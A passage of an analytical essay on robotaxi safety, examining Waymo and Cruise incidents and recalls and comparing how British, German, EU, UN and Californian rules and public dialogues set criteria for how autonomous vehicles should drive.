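Traffic tickets are an even worse measure. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They couldn't write a ticket because state law, as officials interpreted it, allowed tickets only for a human driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Arizona and Texas let police cite the vehicle's owner instead. A fleet could therefore break the same rule equally often in two states but get tickets in only one.

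Publicity, by contrast, makes robotaxis look worse than they are, because people film the ones that do something strange and ignore the many that pass without incident. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, welcomed the IIHS study as a reason to judge AVs by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video".

He is right about crash rates, but a dangerous fault that appears only in rare situations can have little effect on an average over millions of miles. The average also measures only one criterion, so a robotaxi that blocks a street for ten minutes without touching anything does not appear in the IIHS comparison.

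### When stopping is the problem

An AV that stops suddenly when it isn't sure what to do can hurt the people inside, and sudden stops have injured AV test drivers. Braking hard to avoid a pedestrian trades some risk to the occupants for the pedestrian's safety, but braking hard for a shadow is a malfunction that endangers them for no benefit. Injuries from either kind of stop may be missing from crash statistics if the car hits nothing.

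Drivers behind an AV might also fear sudden braking. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smallest in crashes where its cars were hit from behind, but they still did better than human drivers. That counts against the idea that Waymo's cars avoid hitting others by getting hit themselves.

A precaution that works for one car can also fail when many cars in a city take it at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions a power cut in San Francisco during which robotaxis shut down. After the outage, in December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm this first, and that these requests had piled up.

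A check like this is sensible for a single car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the queue grows by 40 cars a minute, each stopped in a road. Riders and the city were both worse off, but the cause was still a trade-off. Waymo had accepted some delay in exchange for a lower risk at each junction, apparently without allowing for thousands of junctions losing power at once.

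In August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian. Cruise said the ambulance had room to pass. If the fire department was right, the cars malfunctioned, since staying there protected nobody.

But pulling over to clear the road can be more dangerous than staying put. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her along the road. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision, and most people expect it, but the software had misclassified this crash. Teoh and colleagues count it as one of the two crashes that damaged public confidence enough to shut down an AV programme.

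In Atlanta, the community objected when Waymo's cars repeatedly circled in a cul-de-sac. Each lap can be slow, lawful and free of crashes. The cars may also have been empty, since Waymo's driverless mileage includes many trips with nobody on board. An objective function that counts only crash risk and the rider's time gives an empty car no reason to leave. The cars may have been waiting there for bookings, which would trade the residents' peace for faster pickups, or the navigation software may have sent them in circles by mistake. Residents would be disturbed either way, but a software repair would fix only the mistake. Residents of Santa Monica have similarly protested against two Waymo charging stations, in a dispute that also led to lawsuits.

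### School buses and flooded roads

American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025 several Waymos stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. The explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo had to submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator:

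1. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, some cars that had stopped for a school bus concluded that they were in its way, or in the way of another priority vehicle.
4. They drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

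In a rulebook, this would be an error in the priority order, with keeping out of a bus's way ranked above staying stopped for it. The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, because the cars' software had not treated the two rules as conflicting. A developer could therefore have tested the ranking and the prediction software separately and missed the danger.

Passing the stopped school bus was still a malfunction, even though two legitimate aims were involved. A bus driver with the red lights on wants everyone to stay where they are, so passing the bus helped nobody. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it decided on a recall in December.

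The Austin school district, which objected most strongly, recorded more violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* puts the total at 19, including one in which a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. At least five happened after Waymo had assured the district that the problem was fixed. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review happened after the update that was supposed to prevent them. So the wrong ranking was probably not the only fault, or the update didn't fully correct it.

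Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That is a fair way to assess risk, but comparing Waymo's 19 violations with the human rate requires knowing how many stopped buses its cars met. Parents also have a normative expectation that a robotaxi will stay stopped for their child's bus, as the law requires. Even if Waymo's cars pass buses illegally less often than human drivers do, they don't meet that expectation.

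NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of Waymos that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. One empty car drove at reduced speed into water on a Texas road with a 40 mph limit. A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, but slowing down doesn't make deep water safe to enter. A planner that compromises between stopping and continuing can do worse than one that picks either.

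### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* gives Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child significantly harder.

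Even if that is true, it concerns only what happened after the child appeared, and the car's speed beforehand also mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. If braking took this car from 17 mph to 6, the same braking would have stopped it from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. By Waymo's figures, the car might have avoided the collision by approaching just over 1 mph slower.

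The calculation assumes that the child would have appeared at the same distance from the car. A slower car would have reached the SUV later, when the child might already have crossed or have run out even closer to the car. But the calculation shows how much the choice of speed could matter. Driving 200 m past a school at 15 mph instead of 17 adds about 3.5 seconds to a rider's trip.

Nothing in Waymo's account suggests a malfunction. The case looks like a trade-off between a faster trip for the rider and a small chance of hitting a child whom nobody could see yet. Comparing the car with an attentive human driver doesn't settle how fast either should pass a school.

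### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's freeway problems began months before California acted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered construction zones, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that closed the lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

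| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo's cars have eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways |
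| 17 November | The state announces the ban, and Waymo confirms that it has suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files recalls over closed lanes and police hand signals |

On 6 November, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while workers clear debris or a crash further ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. If it had got past, it would have been driving at speed on a road that the workers believed was empty.

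California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman, who cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. The DMV had adopted tougher AV regulations in April. It pointed out that the November incidents happened after both an earlier restriction and Waymo's supposed corrections.

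Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*. It suspended all of these trips but continued freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. By 30 November Waymo still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane fault, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that its cars were still off the freeways.

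The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May crash that preceded the recall over hand signals. A Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces an Austin crash report, apparently of the same event, that gives the speed as 8 mph and lists no reported injuries. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November. The fault was a plain malfunction, since no criterion of good driving favours disregarding an officer's signal because the officer is out of sight.

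The construction zones are more complicated. In the June recall, Waymo attributed the behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the zone, or to both. Failing to recognise the zone is a malfunction. The priority error came from a real conflict, because a car that stops or swerves in fast traffic endangers its rider and the people behind, and Waymo's software gave that danger too much weight relative to the danger to workers.

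Riders didn't necessarily benefit either. In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade drove through a construction zone while police pursued it. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

Speed makes these mistakes harder to correct. In the five seconds it might take a remote worker to answer a question, a car travels 35 m at 25 km/h and 139 m at 100 km/h. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* summarises a further explanation from the AV safety researcher Philip Koopman. He thinks Waymo's cars began missing subtle details, such as what a gap between two cones means, after the company moved to software that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. This is plausible, but Waymo's June filing doesn't mention such a change.

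The pattern of the closed-lane incidents supports the DMV's ban, even though they caused no collisions and Waymo's cars crash less often than people. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads a set of cones, the next may do the same, whereas a second human driver may well read them correctly. A week without injuries is weak evidence of safety when a single misreading can send several cars towards the same road crew. The IIHS result doesn't show whether the ban was justified, because it excluded freeways.

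The ban makes riders' trips longer and possibly more expensive, and Koopman told *The New York Times* that losing freeways would hurt Waymo's airport business most. Some trips will move onto city streets, adding traffic for residents. The DMV had good reason to put road crews' safety ahead of these drawbacks because, unlike riders, who can take another taxi, road workers can't choose which cars drive past them.

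### Deliberate changes in driving style

Some of the behaviour people complain about may be intentional. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo made its software more aggressive so that its cars would drive more confidently, and suggests that this may have led to rasher behaviour. No public document establishes that link. The stated cause of the school-bus recall is a change in prediction, and the stated causes of the June freeway recall are wrong priorities and poor recognition.

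Developers have good reasons to make a timid car bolder. *The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) analysed videos people had posted of Waymo's and Tesla's cars in traffic, and found that the cars sometimes failed to yield and sometimes failed to go when someone had yielded to them. Human drivers often settle who goes first through small movements, such as slowing a little early to offer another car the gap. An AV that doesn't recognise the offer stays where it is. The other driver waits, gives up and starts moving, perhaps just as the AV does.

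Videos like these show in detail how a misunderstanding develops, which a crash database cannot. They can't show how often it happens, because people tend to post the drives that went wrong. Making the car more aggressive by simply lowering its threshold for going would fix the hesitation but worsen the failures to yield. A car that better understood other drivers' intentions could accept a gap when somebody offers it and still wait when nobody does.

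Tesla lets the driver choose a speed profile for its Full Self-Driving system. The choices have ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often. The system requires human supervision, so it isn't an AV in the sense used here, but the question of who should choose would also arise if it were. When Tesla reintroduced "Mad Max" in October 2025, NHTSA said that it was in contact with the company and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying the law.

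Driving profiles are a reasonable way to settle disagreements about comfort. They are a poor way to settle disagreements about speed and gaps, because the person who picks the profile shares the risk with people who can't change it, such as a cyclist next to the car.

It is unclear how much a bolder driving style reduces safety. In 2020 IIHS researchers examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes and estimated that seeing better than people and never being drunk or asleep would let AVs avoid only about a third of them. To avoid the rest, developers would have to program the cars to put safety above speed and convenience, according to Automotive Fleet.

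On that estimate, better perception alone would provide about half of Waymo's 68 per cent reduction. The two studies counted different crashes in different places, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that cautious driving accounted for a good part of the reduction. Assertive driving could undo some of that reduction. The IIHS data end in December 2024, too early to show whether this has happened. Waymo could find out by comparing crashes, hard braking and delays to other road users on the same streets before and after each software release.

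## Laws, rulemaking and public deliberation: who gets to set the criteria

A company that compares its cars' crashes and delays before and after a software release still has to decide how much delay to accept for a small drop in risk. Companies usually make that decision alone at present, though legislators, regulators, cities and members of the public have all tried to take over part of it. Their methods differ in who participates, how precisely the result specifies what a car should do, how easily people can revise it, and whether it is known to have changed how vehicles drive.

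### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the minister to set out principles for judging safety. The principles must aim to make AVs' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would be without AVs.

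The principles are still a draft, which the government published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework. So the test has not yet been used to decide whether any car may drive on British roads.

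The Act allows a higher standard, but the department chose "equivalent" in its draft. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that one stricter than the UN's would delay AVs and the safety benefits it expects from them. The first argument is weak because the department's own 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. The second depends on how long the delay would be, which the department doesn't estimate.

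The draft describes the standard through ten unranked principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and driving predictably. One is a fairness principle against "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If AVs cut injuries by 30 per cent overall but raised cyclists' injuries by 2 per cent, the minister would have to decide whether that increase was disproportionate. No principle covers delay to other traffic, and the department left passengers' wellbeing to other parts of the system.

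Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early fleets will be small, some local police records are unreliable, and collision figures are available only after a car is on the road. A rough calculation supports the concern about small fleets. About 30,000 people a year die or are seriously injured on British roads, over some 330 billion vehicle miles, which is one casualty per 11 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 33 million miles without a casualty. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need more than six years to do so.

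The department assumes that AVs that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is doubtful because a software update can change how an AV drives. An examiner who passes a human driver can expect that person to drive in much the same way a month later, but Waymo's cars stopped properly for school buses until an update made some of them drive past.

The last principle also affects how developers train their cars. Data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Copying ordinary traffic would not meet this condition, because many of the recorded drivers would be speeding.

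### German, European and UN standards

Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021 and added detailed regulations in 2022. Under the law, an AV must be able to obey traffic rules by itself. If it cannot avoid harm, it must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. A lorry broken down beside a solid line could trigger this procedure, but the cyclist riding along such a line would not, because the AV can lawfully stay behind the cyclist.

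The procedure puts a person in charge of each exception, which is an advantage over leaving exceptions to software. But it depends on a supervisor being free to answer. During San Francisco's power cut, too many Waymo cars requested help at once for staff to answer promptly.

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official check of a vehicle's design, before it can sell the vehicle. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022 and published on EUR-Lex, require the manufacturer to document that its system is "free of unreasonable safety risks to vehicle occupants and other road users". A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

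Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, compared the German and EU texts with the British Act and an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping. None of them defines safety or risk. The British, EU and UN texts all accept that some risk will remain, but the German regulations contradict one another on this. Suppose a fleet injures people exactly as often as human drivers do on the same streets. It would get three different results:

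- it passes a section that forbids significant danger beyond the risk typical of local traffic;
- it fails an annex whose tests must show that AVs are safer than human-driven vehicles;
- it loses its permit under a section that applies whenever danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", as would every other AV.

The German regulations also forbid AVs to harm traffic flow. An AV that follows the cyclist for 600 m holds up five cars, while one that passes adds some danger, so someone who reads the rules literally could object to either.

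British and German law also differ on when an AV is driving legally. Under the British Act, it must have "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Nolte and colleagues think an AV in Germany could lose its permit after one violation if the law is read literally. They prefer the British approach because it lets engineers make trade-offs openly, and they recommend that developers record their reasons. Most of the group are engineers, and some residents might prefer the absolute German wording. However, no authority could enforce an absolute ban on risk without banning AVs, so officials would have to choose which parts of the law to apply.

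German law can also be precise. At junctions, an AV must keep a time-to-collision of more than 3 seconds, or its manufacturer must justify the deviation with a systematic safety evaluation. A crossing car travelling at 50 km/h would have to be more than about 42 m away.

The newest text is a UN regulation on automated driving systems. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on vehicle standards, approved it on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called this the adoption of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, but the regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object in a treaty notice dated 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

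Under the regulation, an AV's safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, includes a Japanese official's explanation that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

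This leaves developers a lot of freedom. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, and no single approach would count as better. It also includes a British proposal from May 2026 that mentions comparisons with a reference driver and assessments of behaviour as two possible approaches. The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes, as with the two models in the lane-keeping regulation.

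The new regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic, which addresses the community's interest in efficiency. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes another British proposal, which would make clear that an AV may join a motorway, slow for a traffic light or wait to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. The proposal gives no maximum wait, so an AV that waits an average of 80 seconds for a 15-second gap could be considered to be either interacting normally or disrupting traffic.

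The regulation has not yet taken effect, but on 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments for a second phase, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. One amendment would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

### Federal, state and city powers in the United States

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while states and cities regulate driving. This division worked when a carmaker built the brakes and a licensed driver decided when to use them, but an AV developer does both. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, they broke a state driving law, and the remedy was a federal recall for a defect in the vehicle.

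California's regulations require a developer to certify that it has designed its cars to obey the state's vehicle code and local traffic rules, except when breaking them is necessary for the safety of the occupants or other road users. This exception is wider than the one D'Amato and colleagues would allow, because it doesn't require an imminent collision. A developer could argue that following a cyclist for 600 m provokes dangerous overtaking by the drivers behind, so crossing the line makes everyone safer. It couldn't justify the crossing by saying it saves the rider 101 seconds. The developer makes this judgement when it writes the software, before any official could review a particular crossing.

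Since July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Before then, police in San Bruno could not ticket a driverless car for an illegal U-turn. The notice carries no fine, but the company must pass it on to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. For a company with a large fleet, this is probably a stronger threat than a ticket, because losing access to a city would matter much more than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

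California's cities can design streets and control land use, but they can't decide whether robotaxis may operate, how many there may be or how they drive. The DMV licenses the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission licenses services that carry passengers. Gilbert proposed that a body like the commission define good driving for a community, but in August 2023 the commission overrode San Francisco's own officials. It let Cruise and Waymo charge fares at all hours throughout the city, although the officials objected that stopped robotaxis had obstructed firefighters.

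A California bill that would have given cities some control over robotaxi services failed in 2024. In autumn 2025, after a Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat, San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder called on the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars, also without success.

A county vote would have included far more people than a commission hearing does, but they could only have banned robotaxis or accepted them. Voters who disliked cars that block fire engines could not have asked for cars that move out of the way. A ban would also have taken the service away from people who cannot drive and depend on it.

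Santa Monica used a power it does have when it ordered Waymo to stop overnight operations at two charging lots, after nearby residents complained about beeping and lights at night. In December 2025 Waymo sued to block the order, and the city sued Waymo over the nuisance. Some of the noise is hard to avoid because federal rules require electric cars to make a sound at low speed, including in reverse, so that blind people and other pedestrians can hear them. The city can't change the sound, so it tried to limit when and where the cars make it. Even if the city won completely in court, it would still have no say in how the cars drive, for example when they pass a school.

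### Ethical goal functions

Nick Reed, a British transport consultant, and his colleagues proposed in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021) that public authorities should help write the objective function. They examined two kinds of rule-breaking, speeding and mounting the pavement. On a narrow street, an AV might have to put two wheels on the pavement to let an ambulance through. Human drivers use discretion in such cases, and terms such as "due care" leave room for it. Reed and colleagues argue that existing traffic rules therefore don't suit AVs, but that a separate set of rules for AVs would be inappropriate.

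Under their proposal, governments would define an "ethical goal function" with input from citizens. It would specify what the car should try to achieve, and developers would work out how. For the ambulance, it might give some weight to each second saved for the patient and much more to any risk to people on the pavement. In IET's *Autonomous vehicles need ethics so they can break road rules report finds*, Reed adds that developers could still differentiate their products "according to brand values".

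Penalties set by individual brands could undo the public decision unless the authority limits them. Suppose the authority fixes the earlier penalties of 200 points for crossing the solid line and 1,000 points for each metre of missing clearance, but lets each brand set its own penalty for delay. At 1 point a second, following the cyclist scores 101 and the AV stays behind. If a sportier brand chose 2 points a second, following would score 202, more than the 200-point penalty for crossing the line, so its cars would cross. To keep every brand's cars behind the cyclist, the authority would have to cap the delay penalty at about 1.98 points a second. But a slower cyclist or a longer line would change the result again, so the authority would need to test the function on many roads to know what driving behaviour its rules produce.

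Officials could revise an ethical goal function precisely. If residents found the AVs too timid, the authority could change one weight, publish the reason and have every developer adopt the change. But someone would still have to combine the views of people who disagree, and Arrow's theorem applies to any group ranking an authority might use for this. No government is known to have adopted an ethical goal function, so its effect on driving is unknown.

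### What people said in public dialogues

Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst pointed out in *How should automated vehicles interpret the rules of the road?* (2021) that research on attitudes to AVs had neglected how people expect the vehicles to behave. The British government has since commissioned a dialogue on that subject. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), written by Reed Mobility (Reed's consultancy) and the research company DG Cities, describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, questioned experts, sorted traffic scenarios and discussed evidence. They answered a survey before and after the workshops.

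| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for AVs? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Some of the 61 people who answered yes may have approved a stricter test than the one the government later proposed. The organisers showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving, and many accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The report concludes that the standard should match only the very best drivers. In its draft, published three months later, the government promises a standard above the average driver, which is easier to meet.

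Participants also disagreed about cases like the cyclist and the solid line. Rural non-drivers wanted AVs to follow the Highway Code without deviation, though some would allow a car to break the law to avoid an accident. Rural drivers wanted AVs to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to frustrate everyone else by being too cautious. Under the draft principles, AVs should comply with road markings, which is closer to the non-drivers' view, but the Act already required legal driving before the workshops.

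People agreed more about who should decide. They thought the government should set the benchmark, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification and 16 chose real-world results such as collision data.

The department built its draft principles around behaviour partly because workshop participants had described good driving that way, although responses to its call for evidence also supported this approach. The same consultation paper cites a DG Cities survey suggesting that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support, but the department chose "careful and competent". None of this work has yet affected any vehicle's software.

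DG Cities' *What makes a self-driving vehicle feel safe?* describes an earlier project, the D-Risk programme, which surveyed 651 people and held six workshops across the UK to help build a driving test for AVs. The programme found that drivers and passengers experience safety differently, so a test based only on drivers' concerns would miss some of passengers' worries. A test can turn a worry into a situation that a car must handle, such as a child stepping out between parked vans, which is more useful to an engineer than a general wish for considerate driving. However, developers don't have to take the test unless a regulator adopts it.

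Some public engagement has purposes other than setting criteria. The Department for Transport's *Great self driving exploration* widened participation by going to areas that earlier research had missed, but its aims included learning how to communicate safety information and how exposure to the vehicles changes people's awareness. Research like this can help a government explain a decision without giving participants any part in making it.

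### Private decisions and the objections to public ones

If no public body sets a criterion, the developer does. The law often allows this deliberately, as the proposed UN guidance does by letting manufacturers choose how to apply the standard. One advantage is that the developer's engineers understand the system and can update a whole fleet in under two weeks, as Waymo did after the school-bus violations. The company also has reasons to make its vehicles drive well, because it can otherwise lose customers, lawsuits and permits. But cyclists aren't its customers, and a company that makes its riders wait for cyclists' benefit may lose business to one that doesn't.

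| Who sets the criteria | Who takes part | How precise | How people revise it | Known effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ministers | Officials, Parliament, anyone who answers a consultation | Ten general principles | Another statement | None yet |
| German legislators | Parliament and the federal ministry | General duties and a few figures | Amendments, with evaluations until 2030 | Binding on approved vehicles, but nobody has isolated the effect |
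| UN forum | Governments, with industry bodies present | A general standard and a safety case | Votes on amendments | None yet |
| California agencies | Officials and developers, with public comment | General rules and specific orders | New rules or immediate restrictions | Clear: the November 2026 order took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways |
| Public dialogues | Dozens or hundreds of residents | Broad preferences | Another dialogue | None known |
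| Developers | Engineers, lawyers and managers | Exact | A software update | Direct |

The methods that include the most people have the least visible effect, while the most precise decisions are made in private. One objection to making those decisions in public is that industry would capture the process anyway, and there is some evidence for this. OICA, the international carmakers' association, takes part in the UN forum. One of the California commissioners who voted for the 2023 expansion had worked as a lawyer for Cruise. In Britain, industry respondents argued against a standard higher than "careful and competent", and the government chose "careful and competent" in a paper that relied on Waymo's own research to show how safe AVs can be.

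None of this proves that companies got a rule that wasn't in the public interest. Regulators need to know what the technology can do, and developers know most about it. A public process at least leaves a record of which arguments the government accepted and who made them, whereas outsiders have no such record when a company chooses a delay penalty internally. The best protection is probably an independent body that checks the evidence itself, which is what the British participants preferred. It would cost money and need engineers whom the industry also wants to hire.

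Others object that the subject is too technical. When the developer Five AI suggested a digital version of the Highway Code, the Law Commissions that advised the British government replied that it might be desirable but would be "extremely difficult to produce". Workshop participants also knew little about collision rates. But people can say what they want without choosing weights. A panel could watch an AV follow a cyclist for 20, 60 and 100 seconds and say when it should pass, and engineers could then find weights that produce that behaviour. Participants in Norfolk raised requirements, such as recognising horses and reversing on single-track lanes, that an engineer in a city could easily overlook. The engineers' work would still need checking, because two competent teams translated the same Nevada laws differently.

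The third objection is that local control would produce rules that vary from place to place. A robotaxi travelling from San Francisco to San Jose passes through three counties, and might have to change its driving style twice on the way if each county set its own rules. Supporters of local control can reply that human drivers already adjust to speed limits and parking rules that change at city boundaries, and that a car with a digital map can do so more reliably.

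The reply is right about the car but understates how much testing local settings would require. If each city could choose between two options for each of ten settings, a developer might have to test 1,024 combinations, and some settings could interact in unexpected ways. A state could keep this manageable by offering cities a short list of settings it had already tested, such as a limit on how long empty cars may wait in a residential street, while keeping braking, following distances and responses to emergencies the same everywhere. Residents of a cul-de-sac where empty cars keep circling would then have a remedy without each county writing its own rules for how a car drives.
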